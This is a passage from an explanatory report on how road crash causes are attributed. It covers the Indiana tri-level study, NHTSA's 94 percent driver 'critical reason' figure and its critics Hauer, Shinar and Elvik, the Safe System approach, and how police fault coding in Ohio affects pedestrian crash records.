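The technicians' totals were similar, at 90.3 percent for human factors and 34.9 percent for environmental ones. But the two teams often disagreed about individual crashes. In a sample of 219 crashes that both had investigated, they agreed on only 24 percent of the factors that either had named, and on 30 percent of the driver's direct errors, such as not looking properly. Usually one team had listed a factor that the other had left out. The comparison was strict, since it counted a disagreement even if one team thought a factor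 merely possible. Still, investigators who all find human error in about nine crashes out of ten may disagree about what the error was.

### Putting numbers on the ratings

In the last year of data collection, the team tried a more explicit method. For each factor, each specialist estimated the probability that it had been present, E, and the probability that removing it would have prevented the crash if it had been present, I. The team averaged the estimates and multiplied them to get what it called the derived involvement:

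derived involvement = average E × average I

Suppose the team investigating Zipper's crash suspects that the driver was daydreaming. The three specialists put the probability that he was at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which averages 0.8. They also put the probability that an attentive driver would have avoided the pedestrian at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The derived involvement is the product of the two averages, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If two estimates of the same probability had differed by 0.4 or more, the specialists would have discussed the factor and rated it again.

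The product can be low for different reasons. Investigators can photograph a half-hidden sign, so E for the sign is close to 1, but it is uncertain whether a clear sign would have slowed the driver. For daydreaming, they first have to work out what the driver was thinking about before the collision.

The specialists would most likely have called the daydreaming, with its score of 0.64, a probable cause. The study's original definitions would make it only a possible one, since "probable" was supposed to mean about 0.8, but the specialists used the words more generously. In 408 judgments about 36 crashes, the median score was 0.90 for factors rated certain, 0.73 for probable ones and 0.42 for possible ones. About three quarters of the "probable" factors scored below 0.8. The researchers estimated that the best dividing lines for "probable" were 0.56 and 0.84.

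The published percentages are based on the specialists' verbal ratings, not their numerical scores. With a real 80 percent threshold, the human figure would probably have been between 71 and 93 percent, though the environmental and vehicle figures would also have been lower. The researchers suspected that the specialists' verbal ratings were too generous and their scores too cautious.

They also checked whether the specialists favoured their own subjects, for instance whether psychologists gave higher scores to human factors. The differences were small and not statistically significant. But the check covered only factors already on the list, so it could not show whether the team had overlooked any.

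### The driver's standard and the road's

Investigators need a standard to judge whether something is deficient. Treat and colleagues compared drivers with an alert, sober person who drives defensively, vehicles with what manufacturers were then building, and the surroundings with a clear, dry road with good visibility. Many ordinary drivers fall short of the driver standard, while a 1970s car met the vehicle standard if nothing on it was broken or worn. The researchers acknowledged that they would have found many more vehicle causes if they had expected cars to have radar-operated brakes. Hauer objects to definitions of this kind.

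In the study, a problem with the road could also count as a driver's error. The most common cause was improper lookout, meaning that a driver did not look or looked without seeing. It was at least a probable cause in 23.1 percent of the crashes. The researchers re-examined 46 drivers who had made this error. Nineteen had looked and failed to see the other car, and 19 had not looked in the right direction. Something was blocking the view of 18 of the 46. If a driver pulled out past a tall hedge, the study could count the hedge as an environmental cause and the driver's failure to take extra care as a human one.

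The researchers warned that a cause and its remedy may lie in different areas. If drivers fail to notice that traffic ahead is slowing, better brake lights or automatic brakes may help more than telling them to pay attention. They wrote that their tables alone could not show where safety efforts should go.

Treat and colleagues also knew about hindsight bias, and cited Walster's and Fischhoff's experiments. They cautioned that, because of this bias, removing a cause that investigators find in a certain share of crashes would not necessarily prevent that share. They admitted that they had no independent way to check their judgements about cause.

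### One critical reason per crash

By 2005 the Indiana data, which came from a single county, were about 30 years old. Congress ordered a national survey, which NHTSA designed largely to help develop and evaluate crash-avoidance technology, such as electronic stability control and lane-departure warnings. NHTSA's report to Congress, the *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), describes how researchers monitored emergency radio to reach crashes before the police cleared the scene.

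The *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey SAS Analytical Users Manual* (Bellis and Page, 2008) lists which crashes qualified. A crash had to happen between 6 a.m. and midnight, someone had to call an ambulance, and at least one light vehicle had to need towing because of damage. The survey therefore left out most minor crashes and all crashes between midnight and 6 a.m. Researchers investigated 6,949 crashes in 24 areas of the country and used 5,470 of them for national estimates. Weighted by their chance of selection, those 5,470 represented about 2.19 million crashes.

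The researchers described each crash as a chain of events. They first identified the critical event, such as a car drifting out of its lane, that made the collision unavoidable. They then chose the critical reason, the immediate reason for that event and often the last failure in the chain. Finally, they recorded other factors that were present and could have raised the risk, called associated factors. They could record many associated factors but normally assigned only one critical reason per crash.

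A case in the 2008 report shows how the rule was applied. On a rainy afternoon, a 1997 pickup tried to overtake a minivan on an urban highway where the road curved left, narrowed from four lanes to three and changed from a downhill to an uphill slope. The driver lost control, and the pickup hit a concrete barrier and then the minivan. The pickup's rear tyres had only 1/32 of an inch of tread left, and the driver had felt the back of the truck slip. The researchers recorded the worn tyres and the wet road as associated factors, and driving too fast for the conditions as the critical reason. That choice is reasonable, since someone driving slowly enough on those tyres might have kept control, but someone driving at the same speed on good tyres might have kept control too.

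In another case, a woman drove past a stop sign and hit a car in the middle of an intersection. Leaves and branches had completely covered the sign, and she said she had looked for one. She was also thinking about an appointment that evening and didn't know the route well. The researchers assigned the critical reason to the sign and recorded her inattention and unfamiliarity with the road as associated factors. So researchers following the rule do not always assign the critical reason to the driver, but a half-hidden sign like Zipper's would have been a harder call.

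NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015), a two-page summary, made the results famous. Researchers had assigned the critical reason to the driver in 94 percent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 percent and to the environment in 2 percent, with the reason unknown in another 2 percent. Recognition errors, such as inattention, made up 41 percent of the driver-related reasons, and decision errors, such as driving too fast for a curve, made up 33 percent.

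The summary's counts, 2,046,000 crashes out of 2,189,000, come to 93.5 percent rather than 94, but the difference is within the estimate's margin of error of 2.2 percentage points either way. That margin covers only the uncertainty from studying a sample of crashes, not the possibility that another researcher would have chosen a different reason for a crash. NHTSA acknowledged in its 2008 report that the choice can be subjective.

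The 2 percent for vehicles is less reliable. NHTSA pointed out that the survey's researchers did not inspect vehicles in detail and mostly recorded problems visible from outside. The Indiana study suggests how much this can miss. Its engineers with a garage found uneven braking from one side of the car to the other to be at least a probable cause in 1.9 percent of crashes, compared with 0.3 percent for its technicians at the scene.

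NHTSA also warned readers not to treat the critical reason as what caused a crash, or as a finding that anyone or anything was at fault. Many readers ignored this. A copy of the summary in the Maine legislature's records ends with a note in which a supporter of a state bill argues that drivers cause 94 percent of accidents and mechanical failure only 2 percent, and that no data show that vehicle inspections make roads safer. But according to the summary itself, nobody had inspected the vehicles in detail. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches to an Emergency Obstacle* (2021), an engineering paper, makes the same mistake when it states that 94 percent of all US vehicle crashes were "due to driver error".

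### What the one-reason rule does

When only one reason is allowed per crash, the share attributed to people depends heavily on how the coder chooses it. In the Indiana data, the specialists found only human causes in 57.1 percent of crashes, and a human cause together with an environmental or vehicle cause in another 35.5 percent. People would account for 92.6 percent of all the crashes if a coder always chose the human cause in the mixed crashes, but only 57.1 percent if the coder always chose the other cause.

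The critical reason tends to be human error because the driver, like Rothman and Greenland's light switch, usually acts last. Recording the last failure makes sense for an engineer designing a lane-departure warning, which has to work in the last few seconds. But a highway department deciding which roads to rebuild needs to know about the earlier links in the chain.

The survey recorded some of those links as associated factors, and NHTSA's 2008 report gives national estimates for both kinds of record:

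| Problem | Crashes with this as the critical reason | Vehicles with this as an associated factor |
|---|---|---|
| Wet or slick road | 26,000 | 473,000 |
| View blocked by the road, an object or another vehicle | 6,000 | 80,000 |
| Tyres or wheels | 19,000 | 192,000 |
| Brakes | 11,000 | 25,000 |

The right-hand column counts vehicles rather than crashes, so a crash between two cars on a wet road can add two to it. But the researchers recorded associated factors for at most three vehicles per crash. Even if every crash on a wet road had involved three vehicles, the number of crashes with a wet or slick road as an associated factor would still be about six times the number with one as the critical reason.

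In the 2008 report, 16.3 percent of the vehicles had at least one factor related to the road, such as a slick surface, a blocked view or a narrow shoulder. That is about 633,000 vehicles in 2.19 million crashes. The report does not give the number of crashes with at least one environmental factor, but the share with a road factor must be between 10 percent, if every crash involving these vehicles had three of them, and 29 percent, if each vehicle was in a separate crash. The researchers assigned the critical reason to the road itself in less than 2 percent of crashes.

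David Shinar, a psychologist who worked on the Indiana study, gives a higher figure. His lecture slides, *Crash Causation, Countermeasures, and Policy Implications* (2019), list human factors in 97 percent of the national survey's crashes and environmental factors in 33 percent. The environmental figure is plausible if he also counted weather and glare, which are not in the list of road factors. But he appears to have used all the crashes the researchers investigated, including about 1,500 that NHTSA left out of its national estimates.

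This 33 percent is almost the same as the 33.8 percent from Indiana, but it is weaker evidence about causes. The Indiana specialists judged that each factor had probably caused a crash or made it worse. The survey's researchers noted which factors were present without deciding whether they had contributed, and some of the cars on wet roads would have crashed on dry ones.

To find out whether a factor raises the risk of a crash, researchers have to compare crashes with ordinary driving. Suppose 12 percent of vehicles in crashes are on wet roads. If 12 percent of ordinary traffic is also on wet roads, the rain doesn't raise the risk. If only 4 percent is, wet roads are much more dangerous than dry ones. The survey covered only crashes, so it could not provide this comparison. The same problem affects its evidence about drivers. About 12 percent of them were talking to a passenger or on the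 phone before the crash, but many drivers who don't crash talk too.

### Trucks and newer data

NHTSA had already used the critical reason in the Large Truck Crash Causation Study, which it ran with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration. The study covered 963 crashes between 2001 and 2003 in which somebody was injured or killed. Its best-known result is that 87 percent of critical reasons concerned the driver and about 10 percent the vehicle. These percentages cover only the trucks that received the critical reason, about 55 percent of those in the study, so researchers assigned it to the truck's driver for slightly under half of all the trucks.

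Vehicle problems account for about five times as large a share in the truck study as in the survey of light vehicles. This is partly because trucks are heavier and harder on their brakes, but probably also because state truck inspectors examined them. The inspectors recorded brake problems in 29 percent of the trucks. Even with these inspections, the study classified many faulty brakes as associated factors and somebody's driving as the critical reason.

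The 94 percent figure describes crashes from about two decades ago, before most drivers had smartphones and before automatic emergency braking became common. NHTSA's researchers stopped investigating crashes for the survey on December 31, 2007, and no newer national survey of this kind covers car crashes. Congress ordered a new study of truck crashes in 2021.

Shinar's slides also include a newer analysis, from 2016, of 905 crashes from SHRP 2, a US project that recorded volunteers' everyday driving with cameras and sensors in their own cars. It attributed 88 percent of the crashes to human factors and 12 percent to the environment. The shares add up to about 100 percent, which suggests that each crash was counted under only one heading. Recordings don't depend on drivers' memories, but cameras in a car are better at catching a driver looking at a phone than at showing that a junction is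 badly designed.

Crash reports are another source. *Estimating Uncoded Crash Factors with Tabular Foundation and System One Models* (2026) uses AI models to estimate how often factors such as fatigue, alcohol and animals appear in written accounts of crashes from 2017 to 2025. The estimates can recover details missing from standard coded records, but only those the writer of the account chose to mention. For example, among crashes whose written account mentioned wrong-way driving, the account and the coded record disagreed in 69 percent of cases.

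Shinar compared six studies, including the Indiana study, the national survey and work from Britain and Germany. Across the six, human factors appeared in 88 to 99 percent of crashes and environmental factors in 5 to 34 percent. He asked whether the consistency in the human share lay in the causes of crashes or "in our mindset". He gave the hypothetical example of a 50-year-old whose 2002 Toyota Yaris leaves an old two-lane rural road on a curve at 90 km/h. An investigator who accepts old roads and old cars as normal will record only the driver's speed as a cause, but one who expects a safe curve and a car with modern stability control could also list the road and the car.

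## Whether roads, vehicles and rules should count as causes

The 94 percent figure comes from research into what went wrong in each crash. People who design roads, cars and traffic rules need to know what would make such crashes rarer, and they may not learn that from a list of what went wrong. Ezra Hauer, an emeritus professor of civil engineering at the University of Toronto, thinks the word "cause" should be used to identify what would make crashes rarer. An unlit road or a car without automatic brakes could then be a cause of a crash even if the driver also made a mistake.

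### Looking beyond the last few seconds

Just before a collision, a driver can still brake or a pedestrian can jump back, but it is too late to straighten a curve. Hauer (2020), in *Crash causation and prevention*, concludes that investigators who look for causes in those moments are bound to identify road users as the cause, whatever the road was like. Hauer calls the share of crashes attributed to human error a "quasi-finding" and complains that it gives "false respectability" to safety programmes that mainly target road users.

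He traces the problem to the but-for test, which crash investigators borrowed from the law. In a 2020 talk, he said the law's purpose is to settle guilt and liability, which is different from preventing crashes, according to a write-up by UTTRI, a transport research institute at the University of Toronto. A driver's actions seconds before the impact almost always pass the test, but almost nothing from minutes earlier does.

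Hauer would instead call something a cause if changing it would change how often such crashes happen or how severe they are. This definition applies to a class of crashes rather than to a single crash, as the but-for test does. So the time Zipper's driver left home passes the but-for test but is not a cause in Hauer's sense. The wide lanes at the edge of the town are a cause if narrowing such lanes reduces such crashes, even though nobody can prove that narrower lanes would have slowed this driver.

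The definition also covers conditions that no investigator would call faulty. In slides for the Ontario Road Safety Forum (2019), Hauer discussed an example from the US study of large truck crashes. An SUV turned left at a traffic light, and a tow truck could not avoid hitting it. The researchers attributed the crash to a failure to look, or looking without seeing, and Hauer asked why they had recorded no vehicle or environmental factors. Some traffic lights give drivers turning left a green arrow while oncoming traffic waits, but others give both a green light and leave the turning drivers to find a gap. If the arrow would prevent many such collisions, its absence is one of their causes in Hauer's sense, even though the lights were working as designed.

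Hauer overstates how much the but-for test itself excludes earlier causes. The test doesn't limit how long before a crash a cause can occur, and the Indiana team, which used it, found at least a probable environmental cause in about a third of crashes. Investigators leave out earlier causes mainly because of rules they add to the test. They have to be fairly sure about each crash, they may count only conditions that fall below some standard, and in the national survey they could normally name only one reason.

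### One hundred night crashes

An invented example shows how much these rules matter. Suppose 100 crashes happened at night on unlit roads. Every driver was inattentive, and an attentive driver would have avoided all of them. Lighting the roads would have prevented 40 of the crashes, because some of the drivers would have noticed the danger in time. The local design standard does not require lights on these roads.

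| Way of counting | Crashes with inattention as a cause | Crashes with poor lighting as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| One critical reason per crash | 100 | 0 |
| But-for test, only conditions below standard | 100 | 0 |
| But-for test, only causes that are at least probable | 100 | 0 |
| But-for test, if investigators knew everything | 100 | 40 |
| Hauer's definition | 100 | 40 |

Lighting scores zero in the first row because the driver's failure comes last, and in the second because the road meets its standard. It scores zero in the third because investigators cannot rerun a crash with the lights on, so they don't know which 40 crashes the lights would have prevented. Without other evidence, the most they can say about any one crash is that lighting would have had a 40 percent chance of preventing it. The Indiana researchers would have called lighting a possible cause, and a court, which asks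 what is more likely than not, would not accept it as a cause. Lighting would therefore be a probable cause of none of the crashes, although it would have prevented 40.

The last two rows agree, but only Hauer's definition gives researchers a practical way to find the number. They can compare many similar roads with and without lights, or count crashes before and after a town installs them. Elvik (2023), in *Et moderne perspektiv på ulykkesårsaker*, a Norwegian paper on how to think about accident causes, warns that such comparisons can mislead because authorities often act after an unusually bad run of crashes, when crashes would usually have fallen anyway. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and Hauer wrote a standard work on correcting for it.

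Inattention is a cause of all 100 crashes under Hauer's definition too, so he does not excuse the drivers. The definition also does not determine what to do first. Hauer would judge a measure by how common the factor is in crashes, how easily someone can change it, and how much the change would reduce the number and severity of crashes. A publicity campaign that made one in twenty of these drivers attentive would prevent 5 crashes, while the lights would prevent 40. A device that kept half of the drivers attentive would prevent 50, and would be the better choice if it cost no more than the lights.

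The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025) reports that pedestrian deaths in the United States have risen sharply since 2009, and that nearly all of the increase up to 2018 happened in darkness, mostly on urban arterials, the busy through roads of a city. This makes lighting and road layout worth testing as causes, but it does not show that either caused the rise, since drivers and pedestrians also behave differently at night.

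### Where investigators set "normal"

Shinar, who comes from the Indiana tradition, reached a similar view. In the six studies he compared, the human share ranges from 88 to 99 percent. *Crash causes, countermeasures, and safety policy implications* (Shinar, 2019) attributes the familiar figure of about 90 percent to a "threshold bias". Investigators list something as a cause when it departs far enough from what they consider normal, and, as in Indiana, they may expect more of drivers than of roads.

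In his lecture slides, Shinar cites a 1937 study of 148 crashes in Oxfordshire. The police found human causes in 99 percent of them, while engineers found road defects in 76 percent. A crash can have both kinds of cause, so the two results are compatible, but anyone who read only the police figure would have thought the roads were fine.

Researchers in New Zealand have recently broadened what they count as a vehicle factor in a crash. *Contributing Factors to Fatal Crashes* (Wrightson, Mackie and colleagues, 2026) coded 200 fatal crashes from 2024 and compared the 100 that involved only cars and other light vehicles with 100 fatal light-vehicle crashes from 2015 and 2016. In the earlier crashes, 81 percent of vehicles lacked electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. In the later ones, 57 percent lacked either that or anti-lock brakes. Although the later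 vehicles had more safety equipment, the share of crashes with a vehicle factor rose from 79.5 to 91 percent. A key reason was that the researchers had begun to count missing advanced features, such as systems that keep a car in its lane.

Shinar's second lesson is that the remedy need not address the stated cause. Grooves along the edge of a road make a noise when a tyre runs over them, which can rouse a tired driver. A highway department can therefore respond to a crash blamed on fatigue by cutting grooves. Elvik finds this way of talking illogical, and criticises a 1987 handbook in which G. Grime wrote that the most effective remedy may lie in a different area from the main cause. Elvik argues that if crashes have causes, one can prevent them only by removing or controlling those causes, so if grooves would have prevented a crash, their absence was one of its causes.

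Shinar and Elvik would both cut the grooves, so their disagreement is largely about words, but the choice of words affects what researchers count. Someone who follows Shinar can leave a table of human causes as it is and warn readers not to choose remedies from it. Treat and colleagues gave that warning in 1977, but many people still used the human share to decide what to fix. Hauer would change the definition because nobody can know how common a factor is in crashes if investigators do not record it. Lie and Tingvall, in *Are crash causation studies the best way to understand system failures*, would go further and stop using the term "causation", because they think it steers action in only one direction.

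### Road design and crash numbers

By Hauer's standard, a road feature is a cause only if changing it changes the number or severity of crashes. The evidence that sharp curves meet this standard is strong. Elvik found 47 studies in which crashes became more frequent as curves became sharper, and none in which the relationship ran the other way. When he and a colleague analysed curves on rural two-lane roads in Norway, the estimated effect hardly changed whether their model included 6, 10 or 17 variables, which makes it less likely that some other feature of those roads explains it. A before-and-after study of straightened curves found the same pattern.

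All of those curves may have met the standards for their roads. If so, an investigator who counted only substandard road conditions as causes would have blamed the crashes on drivers who took the curves too fast. Many of the drivers were going too fast, but more drivers make that mistake, or crash because of it, on sharp curves.

City streets are harder to study because a driver's expectations may matter as much as the shape of the road. Eric Dumbaugh and colleagues examined crashes and their surroundings in Charlotte-Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, and proposed a model that forecasts crashes from local conditions. Osborne's *Roadway Design is Often Responsible for Driver Error* summarises their explanation, which is that drivers mostly take their cue from the kind of street they are on rather than deciding consciously how to drive. On a narrow street with shops along the pavement, they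 slow down and expect pedestrians. On a wide road with shops set back behind large car parks, they drive as if on a highway and may look towards a pedestrian without noticing them. They also tend to drive at whatever speed feels safe there, even above the limit.

This would explain why Zipper's driver kept going at 40, but the Charlotte crashes are weaker evidence for it than Osborne suggests. She writes that the road and its surroundings are the "primary causes of driver error". Crash records can show that some kinds of street have more crashes than others, but not what the drivers expected, and the explanation depends on those expectations. Dumbaugh's team proposed psychological studies and simulations to find out which features influence behaviour most, so it evidently still considered the question open.

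### The Safe System approach

Many governments now base their road safety policy on the Safe System approach, which involves designing roads, vehicles and speeds so that people's mistakes do not kill. According to Wrightson and colleagues, it began in Sweden in the late 1990s with a policy called Vision Zero, which holds that no loss of life on the roads is acceptable. New Zealand adopted a version in 2010. *Modeling injury severity among motor vehicle occupants*, a recent study of crashes in Ohio, describes the approach's premise as the idea that deaths and serious injuries are avoidable even though human mistakes are inevitable.

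Shinar's slides list four principles. People make mistakes that can lead to crashes. The human body can withstand only limited force. Road users have a duty to take care and obey the law, but those who design, build and run roads and vehicles share responsibility for preventing injury. Every part of the system should be strong enough to protect people when another part fails.

The second principle explains why the approach emphasizes speed. A vehicle's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so Zipper's SUV carried about two and a half times as much energy at 40 mph as it would have at 25. Because some drivers will miss any sign, a safety planner could build a raised crossing that nobody can take comfortably at 40. The Dutch version of the approach adds that a road should make its purpose obvious, which in Zipper's story would mean designing the road so that drivers could tell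 they were entering a town.

Where car traffic is fast, the equivalent is a barrier between opposing lanes. *A safe road transport system*, the doctoral thesis of Sweden's Helena Stigson, reports that no crash on a divided road was severe enough to carry more than a 10 percent risk of serious or fatal injury. Drivers on those roads also made mistakes, but those who drifted left hit a barrier instead of an oncoming car.

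The approach still leaves room for personal responsibility. PIARC's *Reassessing Crash Causation Factors and Crash Types*, part of a road safety manual for engineers, accepts that road users' errors contribute to many crashes but argues against letting these errors dominate the search for remedies. A harder question is how to choose between remedies if no death is acceptable. Shinar and Hauer raised it in their editorial *Crash causation, countermeasures, and policy* (2024), asking whether anyone can really avoid comparing costs and benefits.

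### Sorting fatal crashes by what failed

Swedish researchers turned this approach into a method for classifying crashes. Stigson's *Model for Safe Road Traffic* explains the criteria that she and her colleagues applied to crashes that killed car occupants in 2004. Road users met the criteria if they were sober, wore a seat belt and kept to the speed limit. The researchers judged the car and the road by their safety ratings, and the car also needed electronic stability control. They then asked which failures were linked to each death.

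Of the 230 deaths they could classify this way, the road alone failed in 33 percent, the road user alone in 19 percent and the car alone in 12 percent. More than one failed in the remaining 37 percent. This was the largest group, but the slides wrongly describe it as most of the crashes. In the US national survey, the critical reason was assigned to the environment in only 2 percent of crashes.

In one of Stigson's cases, the people in the car were sober and belted, the driver was within the speed limit, and the car had a safety rating. The road had a 90 km/h limit and nothing separating the two directions of traffic. If the driver had drifted over the centre line after a moment's inattention, an American researcher would have assigned the critical reason to the driver, while a researcher using the Swedish method would have faulted only the road.

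Much of the difference comes from the criteria. Under the Swedish method, drivers must obey three rules, but one who is tired, distracted or bad at judging gaps can still pass. The Indiana team's standard for drivers was much stricter. Stigson's team was also explaining deaths, while the American researchers were explaining collisions. A central barrier can prevent a fatal head-on collision even though it may not stop a driver from drifting.

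In South Australia, Wundersitz, Baldock and Raftery (2014), in *The relative contribution of system failures and extreme behaviour*, used coroners' files on 189 fatal crashes and detailed investigations of 453 non-fatal injury crashes to separate ordinary mistakes from flagrant risk-taking. They defined extreme behaviour as deliberate and dangerous risk-taking, such as driving drunk or far above the speed limit. If road users had obeyed the law or broken it in a less serious way, they classed the crash as a system failure. Extreme behaviour was involved in 46 percent of the fatal crashes, but in only 3 percent of the non-fatal crashes in the city and 9 percent of those in the country.

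In an update, Wundersitz and Raftery (2025), in *System Failures and Extreme Behaviour in Fatal and Injury Crashes*, found less extreme behaviour in more recent fatal crashes. Wrightson's team used similar categories in New Zealand and found much more:

| Fatal crashes | Extreme or reckless behaviour | Illegal but not extreme | No illegal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia, 2008–09 | 46% | 24% | 30% |
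| South Australia, 2014–15 | 30% | 22% | 48% |
| New Zealand, 2024 | 52% | 16% | 32% |

The two studies used different thresholds for speeding, though New Zealand's drivers may also be more reckless. The South Australian researchers counted speeding as extreme only if a driver was more than 50 percent over the limit, or above 150 km/h on a 100 km/h road. In the New Zealand study, 20 km/h over the limit was enough. A driver doing 130 km/h on the same road would therefore be classed as reckless in the New Zealand study but, if nothing else was wrong, as merely illegal in the South Australian one.

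Both countries' figures suggest that reckless drivers matter much more in fatal crashes than in the far more common crashes that cause only injuries. They also show why a single figure for the share of crashes due to human error is of little use to a safety planner. A better junction may help a driver who misjudges a gap but do little for one who races while drunk, yet both count as human error.

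A smaller South Australian study, *How do we prevent and mitigate crashes* (Doecke, Thompson and Stokes, 2020), examined remedies for 116 injury crashes that investigators had attended at the scene. Human errors were the most common contributing factors, but changes to infrastructure were the measures that could most often have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The findings on remedies are judgements about what would have worked, not measured results. Still, the same researchers, looking at the same crashes, gave different answers about what contributed to them and what could have prevented or mitigated them, as Shinar would expect.

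### What changing drivers' behaviour can do

Drink-driving laws, speed enforcement and seat belt laws save lives by changing what people do. Hauer's definition is consistent with this, since it counts drunk driving as a cause if fewer drunk drivers would mean fewer deaths. Lie and Tingvall, who want to drop the word "causation", include seat belts and suitable speed limits in their list of robust measures, along with roundabouts and central barriers.

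Stigson's slides also contain some of the best evidence for the importance of drivers. They compare 217 deaths on Swedish rural roads with the share of ordinary traffic that met certain conditions. This is the comparison with uneventful driving that the US survey could not make. Stigson gives running totals, from which simple subtraction yields three separate groups:

| Kind of driving | Share of traffic | Deaths | Deaths per 1% of traffic |
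|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, belted and not speeding, on a divided road | 33.2% | 11 | 0.3 |
| Sober, belted and not speeding, on an undivided road | 61.6% | 89 | 1.4 |
| Drunk, unbelted or speeding, on any road | 5.2% | 117 | 22.5 |

People who broke at least one of the three rules made up about one-twentieth of the traffic but more than half of the deaths. For the same amount of driving, they died about 21 times as often as people who obeyed all three. Among those who obeyed all three, the death rate was more than four times as high on undivided roads as on divided ones.

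If the rule-breakers had died at the same rate as everyone else, there would have been about 106 deaths instead of 217, roughly half as many. If instead the rule-abiding drivers on undivided roads had died at the rate found on divided roads, there would have been about 69 fewer deaths, nearly a third of the total. The second estimate leaves out any rule-breakers whom a barrier would also have saved. Both estimates are rough, because people who drive drunk may take more risks even when sober, and divided roads often have fewer junctions and gentler curves. But the first is large enough to show that drivers' behaviour matters more than a little.

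In New Zealand, about 98 percent of people wear a seat belt, yet in 34 percent of the fatal light-vehicle crashes the person killed was not wearing one. Alcohol above the limit or drugs were present in 76 percent of the crashes involving an unbelted person. Seat belts save lives, but the few people who still don't wear one are often breaking other laws too, and may be the hardest to influence with another penalty.

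The decline in extreme behaviour in South Australia is more encouraging. Wundersitz and Raftery think a fall in alcohol-related crashes explains at least part of it. Wrightson's team links that fall to people drinking less in general, so it is unclear how much of the fall police enforcement caused.

Cameras in cars have also confirmed that drivers make mistakes before most crashes. Shinar lists a human share of 88 percent for recorded crashes, a figure from a 2016 study by Thomas Dingus and colleagues. The cameras also ran on uneventful trips, so researchers can check whether a behaviour is more common before crashes than in normal driving. A chapter from the US National Academies reports human factors in more than 95 percent of crashes in other detailed investigations, which used reconstructions, hospital data and interviews.

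These results make it hard to dismiss the high human share as a product of careless interviews or hindsight. But they don't refute Hauer's argument, because he accepts that road users could nearly always have done something differently in the last seconds before a crash. Video of a driver looking away from the road doesn't show how many such glances a wider shoulder would make harmless.

### When the system gets the blame by default

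Researchers who look beyond the driver can also define their categories in a way that decides the result. In the South Australian studies, researchers classed a crash as a system failure if nobody behaved extremely. They did not need evidence that the road was faulty or that a better one would have prevented the crash. They attributed 93 percent of injury crashes to the system because only 7 percent involved extreme behaviour. The 93 percent would include a crash in which a driver glanced at the radio on a well-built street and hit the car in front.

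The New Zealand study has a different weakness. It considered four parts of the system (road users, roads, vehicles and the speed environment) and found failures in at least two of them in 99 percent of the fatal crashes, and in all four in 56 percent. But the researchers acknowledged that a failure could be present without contributing much to the crash. For example, they could not tell whether a wet road had mattered or it had just happened to be raining. They also had no sample of trips that ended safely. Many ordinary journeys in rural New Zealand probably involve an old car on a fast road without barriers. If so, many safe trips would show the same two failures, and the 99 percent would be no better as evidence of causes than the associated factors in the US survey.

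The same loose criteria also apply to road users. The researchers found a user factor in all 200 crashes, but a driver's age or a learner's licence could count as one.

Elvik mistakenly argues that something nobody can change cannot be a cause, and so he excludes age, sex, experience and usually expectations. One of his invented crashes does support him well. A driver turning left watches an oncoming van, judges the gap correctly, and hits a pedestrian on a crossing that had been empty on all 2,000 of the driver's earlier trips. Elvik thinks it is pointless moralising to tell drivers to be ready for such rare events. He would build a roundabout, which would place the pedestrian in front of the driver and remove the need to watch the van.

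But a government can give new drivers more experience by requiring more supervised practice before they drive alone. Wrightson and colleagues recommend strengthening licensing rules of this kind. In another of Elvik's invented crashes, a driver distracted by an instrument enters a curve too fast and skids off the road. Elvik leaves distraction out of the conditions that produced the crash, because an attentive driver might also have taken the curve too fast. Yet if attentive drivers do so less often, distraction is a cause under Hauer's definition, which Elvik accepts. He then lists 12 measures that might have helped, including a warning sign, a gentler curve and stability control, but not a law against using such instruments while driving.

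A fair comparison would ask, for every part of the system, how many crashes a realistic change to it would prevent. Wrightson's team describes a pickup that left a winding rural road in the evening and rolled into a paddock. The driver was over the alcohol limit, had taken illegal drugs and was not wearing a seat belt. The pickup was 20 years old, with a two-star safety rating and no front airbags. The speed limit was 100 km/h, although traffic there averaged 62 km/h, and the road had no barrier.

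The police would have every reason to blame the driver, and the researchers recorded failures in all four parts of the system. Neither conclusion helps a government choose between a barrier, a lower speed limit, roadside alcohol tests and a device that stops a drunk person from starting the engine. The government needs to know how many similar crashes each measure would prevent and how much it would cost. Alcohol tests could be the better choice on one road and a barrier on another, even if the drivers on both had made the same mistakes.

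## How police, investigators and reporters record a crash

Researchers need records of many crashes to find out how many a barrier or a street light would prevent, and police officers write most of those records. An officer usually arrives after the collision and has to reconstruct it from the damage, the road and whatever the people involved can say. Knowing the outcome can also cause hindsight bias. The officer then has to fit the details into the boxes on a form. Insurers, courts and reporters often start from that record, so they may never consider a cause that the officer left out.

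### One unit in error

Ohio police record crashes on a standard form with a field called "Unit in Error", according to *The built environment and the determination of fault in urban pedestrian crashes* (Stiles and Miller, 2024). Each vehicle or pedestrian in the crash is a unit. The officer enters the number of the motorist or non-motorist who had "the most causative bearing on the crash", or 99 for any other cause. The national crash survey's researchers also normally chose one reason per crash, but they could assign it to a covered stop sign or a worn tyre, whereas the Ohio field has a single code for everything except the road users.

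The officer also records what a pedestrian was doing, from three options (crossing, walking or playing, and standing), and whether the pedestrian was in a crosswalk. Ohio's crash data include the weather, the road surface and the speed limit. But the form has no box for the distance to the nearest crosswalk, or for anything else about what the street provides for pedestrians. An officer can mention these in a short narrative or a diagram, but not everything in the reports reaches the dataset researchers use.

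If Zipper's crash had happened in Ohio, the officer could have recorded the fog and the 25 mph limit, and would almost certainly have entered the SUV's number as the unit in error. The officer might have mentioned the half-hidden sign in the narrative.

Insurers also need to know who was at fault, because in most US states an at-fault driver's insurer pays for the harm to other people. Insurers can divide the blame, as the jury did in the Turturro case. But under Ohio law, injured people who bear more than half of the fault cannot recover damages from the others. An injured pedestrian could therefore be refused compensation if an insurer agrees with an officer who named the pedestrian as the unit in error. The road authority usually has no part in this dispute unless somebody sues it.

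### Where Columbus pedestrians get the blame

Stiles and Miller studied 2,757 pedestrian crashes that police recorded between 2015 and 2019 in Franklin County, which includes Columbus. Officers blamed the driver in 53.6 percent of them, the pedestrian in 36.4 percent and neither in 10 percent. The researchers used a regression model on 1,518 of the crashes to estimate how each feature was related to the officer's choice, holding the others constant. They left out 445 crashes in which the driver was unknown, because officers never blamed the pedestrian in those.

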